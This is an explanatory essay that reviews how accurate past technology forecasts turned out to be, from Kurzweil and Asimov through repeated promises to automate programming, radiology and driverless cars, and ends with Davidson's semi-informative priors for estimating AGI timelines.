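Karnofsky and Luu also disagreed about how to interpret grades that 34 volunteers gave to 105 of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019. About 12% of all the grades were "true". Luu objected that only 3 of the 105 predictions had an average grade that rounded to "true", and he called the 12% meaningless because volunteers could skip any prediction. Calling it meaningless seems too strong, since 24 of the 34 graded every prediction. The two figures differ mainly because the volunteers disagreed with each other. If half of them grade a prediction "true"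 and half grade it "false", it adds many "true" grades to the total, but its average grade is in the middle. Neither figure is much evidence that Kurzweil's predictions were accurate, and more than half of the grades were "false".

The better standard depends on how the reader wants to use the forecast. Karnofsky wanted to know whether thoughtful people can ever say something correct and non-obvious about the world decades ahead, and Asimov's record is decent evidence that they can. Planning around a futurist's specific statement would be much riskier, and Luu's strict reading is better suited to that use. Kurzweil was the only forecaster both men discussed, so their results may differ partly because Asimov and Clarke were better forecasters than the professionals on Wikipedia's list.

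Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, which is one reason such gradings are rare. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, by Jonny Spicer, describes an attempt by the organisation Sage to automate part of it. Sage used OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 on one newspaper article by Asimov. The model found 10 of the 14 predictions Arb had found in the article, and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb. The four it missed included a space station and a return to the Moon, which it had probably merged with other predictions about space.

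This was a single article, and Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement partly reflects that adjustment. It also doesn't show whether Arb was right. Newer models could presumably grade far more forecasts at little cost, but someone would still have to decide whether a remark about pollution counts.

### Wrong about the event or wrong about the date

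A forecast can fail because the event never happens, or because it happens at the wrong time. Mullins kept the two apart. From her tables one can work out that, of 423 forecasts in the main analysis, 152 came true inside the window and another 84 came true outside it. The remaining 187, or 44%, had not come true at all. Errors about what would happen were therefore more than twice as common as errors about when. (Some of the 187 may still come true, and many concerned population or the economy.)

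Fye and colleagues found that experts named the most events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were best at dates. That makes sense, because an engineer may know that a problem can be solved without knowing when anyone will pay to solve it. Mullins's results support only the finding about dates. Forecasts from measured trends had an average date error of 5 years, compared with 10 for the experts, but about two thirds of the events forecast from trends also occurred, compared with a third of the experts'. Mullins's expert forecasts came almost entirely from the RAND report, so Fye and colleagues' finding about experts may still hold more generally.

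Some of Kurzweil's forecasts came true late, and others have not come true. He predicted that by the early 2000s telephones would translate between languages and answering machines would ask callers why they were calling. Both are now ordinary phone features, but they arrived about two decades later than he expected. He also predicted that most computers would run on carbon nanotubes by 2019, which they still don't. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he began studying technological change because he had noticed that many technology businesses fail through bad timing.

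Postponing a forecast's date can hide an error about what is possible, because the forecast seems only slightly late at any given time. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, so that people could in principle live indefinitely. By 2016 he expected this in 2029. Over those 15 years, the predicted date had moved 18 years later. If it kept moving at that rate, the event would never arrive.

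The data don't support *Amara's law* as an explanation for errors about timing, though people often use it as one. The law, a saying attributed to the futurist Roy Amara, is that we overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. If this applied to dates, short-range forecasts would mostly be too early and long-range ones too late. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the waiting time as often as they underestimated it. Mullins found the same for forecasts of ten years or more, and the errors didn't tend to change direction as the forecasts got longer. The RAND experts' forecasts come closest to fitting the law, because the events they got right arrived about six years early on average, but there were only 19 of these.

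Even this balance makes the forecasters look better than they were, because a date error can be calculated only for an event that happened, which leaves out every forecast of something that never did. The omitted forecasts about new technology were mostly too optimistic, and including them would shift the long-range record towards overestimation, the opposite of what the law predicts. Kurzweil's record leans the same way. Karnofsky reports that Kurzweil's predictions for ten years ahead were broadly true about as often as they were broadly false, but that for twenty years ahead the false ones outnumbered the true by almost three to one.

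Still, Amara's law is about the effects of technology, and these studies mostly graded forecasts of events. The law fits the history of electric motors in factories quite well. Important technologies that nobody forecast would also support it, but the graders didn't look for them. The law may describe how societies react to inventions, but it gives little reason to move the date of a long-range forecast earlier.

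### What the better forecasters had in common

Luu found no good forecasters on Wikipedia's list, so he looked elsewhere. Steve Yegge, a programmer then at Amazon, made nine gradable predictions in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years, and got about half of them right. Microsoft's leaders wrote memos in the 1990s saying that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. Luu didn't score the memos because they gave no clear dates, but he considered their description of the future uncannily accurate.

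The more accurate forecasters knew their subject in detail and examined their own mistakes closely. When Yegge saw Luu's review, he gave himself a lower score than Luu had. The weaker forecasters tended to apply one big idea, such as accelerating progress or quantum physics, to every subject, and to advertise their successes without counting their failures.

Luu admits that he picked the good forecasters from memory, so this comparison may partly reflect luck. Detailed knowledge does not guarantee an accurate forecast. Microsoft's Steve Ballmer was as well informed as his predecessors, but he said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

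The economist Bryan Caplan has the best score, having reported 23 wins in 23 public bets. Luu attributes this to Caplan's habit of betting against other people's rash claims. This strategy is good for winning bets, but a forecaster who uses it will never predict a big change until it is nearly certain.

Extending trends was the most successful method in Mullins's study, but Kurzweil and Dixon also used it, with less success. The difference seems to be how closely they kept to the measurements. Kurzweil based his lifespan forecast on the claim that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, when the actual figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, but he inferred that homes would have a great many of them, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread. A trend in cost can be a good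 guide to future costs without being much help in predicting what people will do as a result.

### Is computing a class of its own?

Forecasts about computing were more accurate than other technology forecasts in several of these studies. Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computing and robotics were more accurate, though they could not explain why. In Kott and Perconti's military sample, forecasts about gathering and processing information scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, or about 3.5% of the time if a half-true forecast counts as a failure.

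Albright's explanation is that computing capabilities were already rising and costs falling in 1967, so forecasters could do well by assuming that these long-running trends would continue. Human hibernation had no comparable trend. The explanation fits Mullins's finding about measured trends, and if it is right, forecasters have this advantage only while the trend continues. Around 2000, many futurists assumed that processors would keep getting faster at the old rate, although Luu recalls that undergraduate courses were already teaching why they probably would not.

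The 80% figure is also rough. A hundred forecasts in nine fields is only about eleven per field, so judging two or three forecasts differently could have changed the figure substantially. Some of the successful forecasts were also fairly safe, since many large companies already used computers in 1967.

The advantage may also be limited to forecasts of what computers can do. Many of Kurzweil's misses involved computing but were about people's habits, such as talking to their machines instead of typing, or doing most of their business with simulated persons. Arb found a similar divide in the three writers' predictions. Of those about what technology would be capable of, 51% were right (110 of 216), compared with 35% of those about how technology would interact with the economy or with culture (61 of 173). Economic forecasts were also the least accurate group in Mullins's study, with 17 successes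 out of 91. A forecast that a computer will be able to do a certain job therefore belongs to a class with a better record than a forecast of what employers will do once it can.

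## What became of earlier promises to automate programming and other skilled work?

People have promised to automate programming since the 1950s, usually predicting both what computers would do and what employers would then need. Most of the tools worked at least in part, but none made programmers unnecessary. Forecasts about radiologists have had much the same result, while the promise of driverless cars seems to be coming true late.

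### FORTRAN and COBOL

In the early 1950s programmers wrote in machine code or something close to it, spelling out each small step for the hardware. John Backus recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that they regarded this as a creative art and spent much of their effort getting around the machines' limitations. Backus led a team at IBM that wanted the computer to do this work, an idea called *automatic programming*. Programmers would write formulas in something like ordinary mathematical notation, and FORTRAN would translate them into machine instructions.

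In a preliminary report, IBM (1954) predicted that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". The report used "programming" to mean working out how to solve a problem, and "coding" to mean translating the solution into machine instructions. IBM estimated that of every dollar a customer spent on solving a problem, less than 25 cents went on analysis and programming, more than 25 cents on staff who coded and debugged, about 25 cents on computer time for debugging, and about 25 cents on running the finished program. Eliminating coding and debugging would therefore cut the cost by more than half. IBM proposed to remove only those two tasks, and it expected many more people to use the computer as a result.

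IBM delivered FORTRAN in 1957. A survey of 26 sites a year later found that over half of them used it for most of their problems. IBM had estimated that a hand-coded program contained 5 to 20 times as many characters as the same problem stated in FORTRAN, so the language did eliminate a lot of coding. Programmers still had to debug their work, because they could write the wrong formula in any language.

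COBOL followed in 1960, from a committee backed by the US Department of Defense. Its statements resembled English sentences, and its supporters hoped that managers could read programs and perhaps write them. It became the standard language of business computing, and many banks still depend on it. But few managers ever wrote COBOL, and companies hired programmers instead.

The consultant Roger Clarke writes that languages of this generation made programmers significantly more productive than assembly language had, and required less skill. Employers responded by hiring more programmers. The number of American "technicians and programmers" rose from 22,000 in 1950 to 181,000 in 1960 and 397,000 in 1970, according to Science and Engineering Indicators' *Science and technology employment, by occupation* (2006). The category is too broad to give an exact number of programmers, but that number clearly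 rose.

### Herbert Simon's deadline

In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, expected that in "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible for machines to replace people in every function of an organisation (quoted in Langlois, 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*). He also thought programming was far more likely to die out as an occupation, because computers would program themselves, than to produce a powerful new elite. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work a man can do" (quoted in AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*).

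By 1985 no machine had come close to what Simon predicted. Langlois nevertheless thinks the essay has aged well, because Simon separated what machines would be able to do from how companies would use them. In his example, a computer is a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than a stenographer at taking dictation. A company would use it mainly for arithmetic, so it would employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though the computer was better at both jobs. This principle, called *comparative advantage*, explains why people might still have work when machines can do everything better, but it doesn't protect any particular occupation, and stenographers have since become rare too.

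### Programming without programmers

In the preface to his 1982 book *Application development without programmers*, the consultant James Martin argued that computers had become cheaper than people, and that the number of programmers per computer was shrinking so fast that most computers "will have to work at least in part without programmers". The programmer Simon Willison quotes the preface in a piece of the same name.

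Martin's solution was a new kind of language, later known as a *fourth-generation language*, in which users described the result they wanted rather than the steps to get it. EDP Analyzer (1981) described one in use at the headquarters of a company called Dart. Three support staff set up a language called FOCUS with twenty standard report programs, then trained office workers over three mornings and an afternoon, by the end of which each worker had created a new report. These first trainees already had some computer experience, so others may have found it harder. In the same decade, INPUT's *Market Analysis* forecast that sales of these languages would grow by 32% a year, enough to quadruple in five years, though it also asked whether the languages were part of the problem.

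Martin's prediction was right in a literal sense, because hardly any computer today has its own programmer. This is mainly because most people got ready-made programs from companies whose programmers wrote for thousands or millions of customers, not because of fourth-generation languages.

Tebbutt (1981) suggested that a British program called The Last One "could become the last one ever written by a human being". The user built a flowchart from menus of steps, such as reading a record from a file, and answered questions about anything missing. The Last One then wrote the program in BASIC. Most of the programs Tebbutt saw were 100 to 200 lines long and took five or six minutes to generate.

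He reported that the programs were free of bugs, but that if one did the wrong thing, the fault would lie in the user's design. The user therefore still had to decide exactly what should happen in every case, which is a large part of programming. The more impressive feature may have been how easily users could revise their designs. Tebbutt explained in *Development of The Last One* (1981) that if they changed the design, or even the layout of the files, the system would rewrite the affected programs.

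The Last One never became a standard tool, and people went on writing programs. Tebbutt's forecast about jobs was much more accurate than his forecast about the product. He expected some coding jobs to disappear but thought a bigger market for computers would create more than enough new ones.

### Diagrams, models and no code

*CASE tools* (computer-aided software engineering) were the next big hope. A designer would draw diagrams of a system, and the tool would check them and generate much of the code. Many companies bought CASE tools in the late 1980s, but the management scholar Chris Kemerer reported in 1992 that about 70% of them were unused a year after their introduction. Scientific American (1994) judged that the software industry was still years, and perhaps decades, short of a mature engineering discipline.

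The Object Management Group, an industry consortium, revived the idea in 2001 under the name *model-driven architecture*. Engineers would maintain an abstract model of a system, and tools would turn it into code for whatever machine the customer had. This worked well for some control software in cars and aircraft, but most other programmers kept writing code directly. The blog post *And Get Rid Of Those Pesky Programmers* (2009) mocked another product, marketed as a way for business analysts to build applications ten times as fast without programmers.

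*No-code* tools let people assemble applications from ready-made parts. In 2017 Chris Wanstrath, then chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub, said that the future of coding was no coding at all. Millions of people now use these tools for websites, forms and office workflows, but organisations still hire developers to build unusual or complicated applications.

| Promise | Works? | Widely adopted? | Effects as large as claimed? | On time? | Programmers unnecessary? |
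|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRAN (1954) | Yes | Yes | Partly: less coding, but debugging remained | No date given | No |
| COBOL (1960) | Yes | Yes | Partly: few managers wrote it | No date given | No |
| Simon's machines for any human job (1960, 1965) | No | No | No | No: due by 1985 | No |
| The Last One (1981) | Yes, for small programs | No | No | No date given | No |
| Martin's fourth-generation languages (1982) | Yes | Yes, mostly for reports and databases | Partly: packaged software did more | No date given | No |
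| CASE tools (1980s) | Partly | No: many bought, few used | No | No common date | No |
| Model-driven development (2001) | Yes, in some fields | No | No | No date given | No |
| No-code tools (2010s) | Yes, for simple applications | Yes | Not so far | No date given | No |

Seven of the eight worked at least in part and four spread widely, but none made programmers unnecessary. These grades involve some judgement, and the list has survivorship bias because people forget tools that never worked at all.

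The zero in the last column is also weaker evidence than it appears, because only some of these people promised to do without programmers. IBM didn't, Martin said only "at least in part", and Tebbutt expected more jobs. Simon made the clearest forecast that the occupation would disappear. Counting only explicit promises of that kind leaves far fewer than eight attempts, still with no successes.

A more modest promise, that programmers could stop doing some part of their job, has come true repeatedly. Hardly anyone writes machine code now. *98% of Developers can't program a computer* (2026), by a software veteran, argues that reducing the need for programming has been the industry's main aim since the 1950s. It argues that the industry has succeeded so well that only a tiny fraction of developers could program a computer without relying on layers of other people's software.

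### Brooks and the limits of better tools

In *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Fred Brooks (1986) gave the best-known explanation of why better tools had not helped more. He divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties come from deciding what the program should do and how its parts should fit together. Accidental difficulties, which include awkward languages and slow computers, come from expressing those decisions in a form the machine can run.

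Brooks thought the essential difficulties of programming were permanent. Programs are complex because few of their parts repeat, and programs also have to fit the arbitrary rules of many institutions and other systems. Users keep asking for changes, and software has no natural shape that a diagram could capture the way a floor plan captures a building.

His main argument was arithmetical. If a share *a* of the work is accidental, a tool that eliminates all of it speeds up the whole job by a factor of

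1 ÷ (1 − *a*)

A tenfold gain is possible only if accidental work takes up at least nine-tenths of the effort. If it takes up half, a perfect tool would double productivity. IBM estimated in 1954 that coding and debugging usually took more than three-quarters of the time needed to solve a problem, so eliminating them could make the work at least four times as fast. Brooks reported that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain, which is about what one would expect from removing accidental work that took up 80% of the effort. But a gain that large leaves much less accidental work for the next tool to remove.

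Brooks therefore predicted that no single development in the next ten years would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity. He applied this to AI too, writing that "the hard thing about building software is deciding what one wants to say". He agreed with the computer scientist David Parnas, who had called automatic programming "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was presently available". Brooks allowed exceptions, such as systems that generated sorting programs, where a few numbers describe the problem and experts already know which method suits each case.

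Brooks's prediction held up well, since few people would credit any one tool of the following decade with a tenfold gain. His argument for it is less secure. He believed that essential work took up most of a programmer's time, but he had not measured it. A tool that only speeds up coding can also help with the essential work. Brooks thought that clients could not know exactly what they wanted until they had tried some versions of a program, and faster coding lets them try more versions.

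Brooks also pointed out that when *n* users share a program, its developers become in effect *n* times as productive. By that measure, packaged software has brought gains far greater than tenfold, without anyone writing code faster. His limit applies only to tools that leave the essential work to people. It would not apply to a machine that could question the client, design the system and revise it after complaints, so its relevance to AI depends on how much of that work AI can do.

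### Did cheaper software create more programmers?

Even if programmers became five times as productive, companies did not cut their number to a fifth. The usual explanation is that software became cheaper and customers wanted much more of it. The publisher Tim O'Reilly adds that programs became more ambitious. For example, as successful websites grew more complex, the work split between "frontend" programmers, who handled what the user saw, and "backend" programmers, who handled the servers.

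Whether employment rises depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose productivity rises by a factor of *p*, the price falls in proportion, and the elasticity is a constant *e*. Sales then rise by a factor of *p*<sup>*e*</sup>, and since each programmer produces *p* times as much, the number of programmers changes by a factor of

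*p*<sup>*e* − 1</sup>

If productivity rose fivefold and the price elasticity of demand for software were 1.5, the number of programmers would rise to about 2.2 times its earlier level. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would fall to about 45% of that level. The same tool can therefore create or destroy jobs, depending on how much more software people want when it gets cheaper.

The number of people in U.S. computer occupations rose from 450,000 in 1970 to 4.6 million in 2014, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Occupations in Information Technology*. Their share of the labour force grew from 0.6% to 2.9%, according to the Bureau's *Information Technology Workers*.

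*Computer Manpower Outlook* (Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues, 1974), a government forecast, predicted that easier languages and packaged programs would moderate the demand for programmers during the 1970s. It projected that the combined number of programmers and systems analysts would rise by about half over the decade. The Census Bureau's count of computer workers, which uses somewhat different categories, rose by 74%.

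This history does not prove that better programming tools caused the growth in employment, because hardware was getting cheaper at the same time. Brooks estimated that the price-performance of computers had improved a millionfold in thirty years. Annual sales of personal computers rose from 40,000 in 1976 to more than 6 million in 1984, and every one of them needed software. The employment totals don't show what would have happened if programming had stayed as laborious as it was in 1954. Employment might have grown even faster, or software might have cost so much that few people bought a computer.

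Demand doesn't always keep up with productivity. Langlois notes that a worker in Adam Smith's time made fewer than 5,000 pins a day, and that by 1980 one person minding 24 machines could make about 6 million. People did not want nearly that many pins, so few people make them today. In computing, the United States had about 300,000 keypunch operators in 1970, who typed data onto cards. Critchlow and colleagues correctly expected their numbers to fall, and the occupation has since vanished.

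The number of people with the narrower job title "computer programmer" has also fallen. FRED's *Employed full time* data, from a survey of households, show 689,000 full-time programmers in 2000 and 352,000 in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* describes these workers as mostly turning other people's designs into code, and projects that their numbers will fall by a further 6% between 2024 and 2034, partly because of automation. By contrast, the bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* reports about 1.7 million software developers in 2025 and projects 10% more by 2035.

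Some of the apparent shift from coders to designers reflects new job labels rather than the effect of tools. In *How many programmers are there?*, the historian Nathan Ensmenger points out that statisticians had added many new computing categories by 2000, which probably moved some programmers into other groups. Even the current number of programmers is uncertain, since for 2024 the household survey gives 325,000 full-time programmers and the bureau's occupational profile gives 121,200. The broad totals for computing jobs are more reliable, and they rose through every generation of tools from FORTRAN to the web.

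### Radiologists after ten years

Forecasts about other skilled jobs can show whether programming is unusual. Some predicted the right event too early, while others were wrong about what would happen.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of *deep learning* (the method behind most modern AI), said that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him calling it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, distinguishes this prediction from Hinton's advice about training.

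Ten years have now passed, and the advice was clearly wrong. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that the number of active American radiologists had grown by about 10% over the decade and that there was still a huge shortage. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports an official projection of another 5% growth by 2034. A radiology residency takes about five years, so if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, there would have been no new radiologists from around 2021. The New Republic's writer, a young doctor, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

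Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, adds that the San Francisco Bay Area has a shortage of 600 imaging technicians. This is weaker evidence because technicians operate the scanners, while Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the images.

Hinton's prediction about what AI could do was much better than his advice. He was partly right about image analysis, though perhaps somewhat early, but wrong about employment, at least for the decade he named. He has since said that he meant only image analysis, and AI does match or beat radiologists on some of those tasks. But as *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* notes, radiologists spend more of their time on other things, such as talking to patients and colleagues. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Knowable Magazine that even an AI that was more reliable on average would make some mistakes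 that people would not. Radiologists therefore still have to check its decisions, which uses up some of the time it saves.

### Driverless cars

Promises about driverless cars often included specific dates. In 2016 Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021. That year John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years, and that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. None of this happened. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company that was developing their driverless cars, in 2022.

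Waymo did, however, open a fully driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, and its cars now give more than half a million rides a week, as Fortune reported in November 2026. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The service is still small, with weekly rides equal to well under 1% of the more than 200 million trips and deliveries Uber handled each week worldwide in 2025.

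The same report said that on November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to carry passengers on city streets.

Driverless cars therefore pass the first of the four tests where they operate, and have only begun on the second. Forecasts of when they would work were too early, by several years for a city service and by longer for travel anywhere. Zimmer's forecast about car ownership had not come true by 2025, and it is too early to know whether it ever will. An investor who relied on his dates would have done badly, and so would one who concluded in 2022 that the technology had failed.

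### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, which they defined as a probability above 70%. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first used official task descriptions to judge whether each of 70 occupations could be automated. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on these judgements and applied it to 702 occupations. The model estimated each occupation's probability of automation from how much it depended on skills that were hard for computers, such as handling objects in cramped spaces, persuading people and having original ideas.

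Journalists often described the 47% figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne had said only that these jobs could technically be automated, "perhaps" within a decade or two, and they did not try to estimate how many of them employers would actually automate. The forecast of mass unemployment has failed so far, since the United States had about 20 million more jobs in 2025 than in 2013. The claim about what computers could do can't be fully judged until about 2033, when the two decades end.

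Some of the individual scores already look poor when compared with events. Accountants and auditors scored 94%, yet the United States still employs about 1.5 million of them. Computer programmers scored 48% and developers of applications only 4%, a ranking that now looks odd because the technology has turned out to be good at writing code.

One problem is that the model gave each occupation a single score. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn instead used the tasks that individual workers reported doing, and estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. People with the same job title often do different things, and many jobs that seem routine include some work that is hard to automate. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) similarly suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

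## How is a historical record turned into a probability?

Every past attempt to make programmers unnecessary has failed, so the base rate of success is zero. The next attempt could still succeed, because every invention has a base rate of zero until somebody makes it work, as the aeroplane had in 1902. Forecasters therefore need a way to turn a run of failures into a probability that is small but not zero. Some of the most detailed work on this concerns *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a broader target than automated programming.

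### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has some fixed chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The answer is the same as if the observer had started with two imaginary days, one on which the sun rose and one on which it didn't. If an event has failed to happen in all of *n* trials, the imaginary success is the only one among *n* + 2 observations, so the chance of success on the next trial is

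1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this rule to AGI. Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. AI research is usually said to have begun at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, and nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020, which makes 65 failed years. The chance for 2021 is then 1/67, or 1.5%. The chance of failure over a longer period is the product of the chances of failure in each year. These run from 66/67 in 2021 to 81/82 in 2036, and each denominator cancels the next numerator, leaving 66/82. The chance of success within those 16 years is therefore 1 − 66/82, or about 20%.

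The same rule would have given the scientists at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. It would have given the same chances for fusion power or a cure for cancer. The figures also depend on how long a trial lasts, which is an arbitrary choice. The ten-year chance rises to 99% if a trial lasts a month instead of a year, and drops to 83% if it lasts two years.

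Laplace's rule lowers the probability of success only in response to past failures. It leaves out what anyone in 1956 could have known, that ambitious research rarely succeeds within a year, so its estimates are too high for later years as well as the first. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. The rule gives the building about an even chance of coming down within another month, though most buildings last for decades. The rule works better for something that has already lasted much longer than anyone expected, because the record then outweighs people's initial beliefs.

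### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's basic idea but replaced its hidden assumptions with four inputs that the forecaster chooses explicitly. He calls the result a *semi-informative prior* because it uses some general knowledge about research but nothing about how AI works or how good it has become.

The forecaster picks a start date and decides what counts as a trial. Failures before the start date provide very little evidence. Davidson begins with a start date of 1956 and treats each calendar year as a trial. The forecaster then chooses the *first-trial probability*, *p*, which is the chance of success in the first trial, and the number of *virtual successes*, *v*, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate.

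Virtual successes get their name from Laplace's imaginary observations. The forecaster pretends to have already seen *v* successes, along with enough failures to make the share of successes equal to *p*. That takes *v*/*p* observations in all. After *n* real failures, there are *v* successes among *v*/*p* + *n* observations, so the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 ÷ (1/*p* + *n*/*v*)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which *p* is 1/2 and *v* is 1.

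Davidson chooses *p* = 1/300 and *v* = 1. After 65 failed years, the chance of success in 2021 is 1 ÷ (300 + 65) = 1/365, or about 0.27%. The chance of failure is 364/365 in 2021, 365/366 in 2022, and so on up to 379/380 in 2036. Multiplying these gives 364/380, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 1 − 364/380, or about 4%. Laplace's rule gave a chance almost five times as high.

The next table shows how the forecast changes with *p*, keeping the other inputs the same:

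| First-trial probability | Chance of success in the first 100 years | Chance in 2021, after 65 failures | Chance between 2021 and 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 0.87% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 0.61% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 0.27% | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 0.09% | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 3% | 0.03% | 0.5% |

With *p* = 1/300, the 65 failures lower the yearly chance of AGI by less than a fifth, from 1/300 to 1/365, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries shouldn't be surprised to have waited 65 years. Under Laplace's rule, the same failures lower the chance from 1/2 to 1/67. Davidson concludes that decades of failure can't by themselves justify a very low forecast. Within his framework, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must have believed from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

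The number of virtual successes, *v*, represents how sure the forecaster is of *p*. Suppose *p* is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. The yearly chance falls only to 1/105 if *v* is 10, but to 1/600 if *v* is 0.1. Davidson thinks 1/105 is too high, because nobody knew in advance how hard the problem was, and 1/600 is too low, because 50 failures are not very surprising when the yearly chance is 1/100. He prefers values of *v* between 0.5 and 1. With *p* = 1/300, raising *v* from 0.5 to 1 changes the forecast for 2036 only from 3.6% to 4.2%.

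The start date affects the forecast less when years are weighted by how fast technology was advancing. One could argue that people have wanted to automate their work since civilisation began, and starting the count in 5000 BC adds nearly 7,000 years without success, which lowers the forecast to 0.2%. But far less was invented in a typical year of the Bronze Age than in a year of the 20th century. With the weighting, Davidson counts the whole period from 5000 BC to 1956 as only about 139 modern years, and the forecast is 3%.

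### Estimating the first-trial probability

The most important input is therefore *p*, which nobody can observe. Davidson estimates it by asking how often comparable efforts have succeeded over a longer period and working backwards. If *v* is 1 and comparable efforts have a chance *s* of succeeding within *m* years, then

1/*p* = 1 + *m* × (1 − *s*)/*s*

A 25% chance within 100 years gives 1 + 100 × 0.75/0.25 = 301, so *p* is about 1/300.

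That 25% comes from the reference class Davidson considers most relevant, which is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. They come from fields that succeeded, so he chose 25% as a conservative figure to allow for survivorship bias. A more optimistic reading, with a 50% chance within 50 years, would make *p* about 1/50. He thinks the chance within 100 years should be at least 3%, which makes *p* at least about 1/3,000.

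Two other classes give upper limits on *p*. Davidson assumes that two developments in history transformed work and society as much as AGI might. After allowing for the faster pace of modern technology, he infers that *p* should be below 1/130. He also considers the other transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If *p* were much above 1/100 for all of them, a forecaster would have to expect world-changing inventions implausibly often.

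The best data are on notable mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. That rate comes from a period when people did nearly all of the solving, which was no longer the case by 2026. Even in 2021, Davidson considered conjectures the least informative of his four classes, because he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

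He weighs these classes informally and favours values of *p* between 1/1,000 and 1/100, but accepts that others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's guide to the method, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), warns that the conclusions depend heavily on the choice of reference classes.

Counts of heralded technologies can be used to estimate *p*. About 5% of the 101 medical promises were in licensed use after roughly 20 years. Putting this into Davidson's formula gives 1 + 20 × 0.95/0.05 = 381, so *p* is about 1/380, close to his own figure. Between 20% and 70% of the technologies on Gartner's charts were adopted over a similar period, which puts *p* between roughly 1/80 and 1/10. But many of them already worked when Gartner listed them, so their adoption rate is a poor guide to the chances of a technology nobody has built.

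### Counting researchers or computing power

A calendar year counts as one trial whether ten people or ten thousand are working on the problem. Davidson therefore tried a second definition, counting each 1% increase in the total years researchers have worked on AI as a trial. He used percentages because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort AGI would need.

To choose *p* for these trials, he assumed that the calendar-year figures would be right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research. He estimated from the number of published papers that AI research grows about 11% a year. At that rate, AI has about two and a half times as many trials each year as a typical field. The 65 failed years then count as about 163, and the 16 years to 2036 as 40. The chance of success by 2036 is 1 − (299 + 163)/(299 + 163 + 40), or about 8%. Faster growth adds to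 both the past failures and the future chances, but overall it doubles the forecast.

In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. Computing was getting cheaper and companies were spending more on it, so Davidson expected a great many of these trials before 2036. His central estimate was 15%. Part of the increase in his estimate came from giving half the weight to a much later start date, when developers first used about as much computing as a human brain does in two weeks.

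He assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use between $100 million and $100 billion worth of computing. The lower end already looked out of date in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train.

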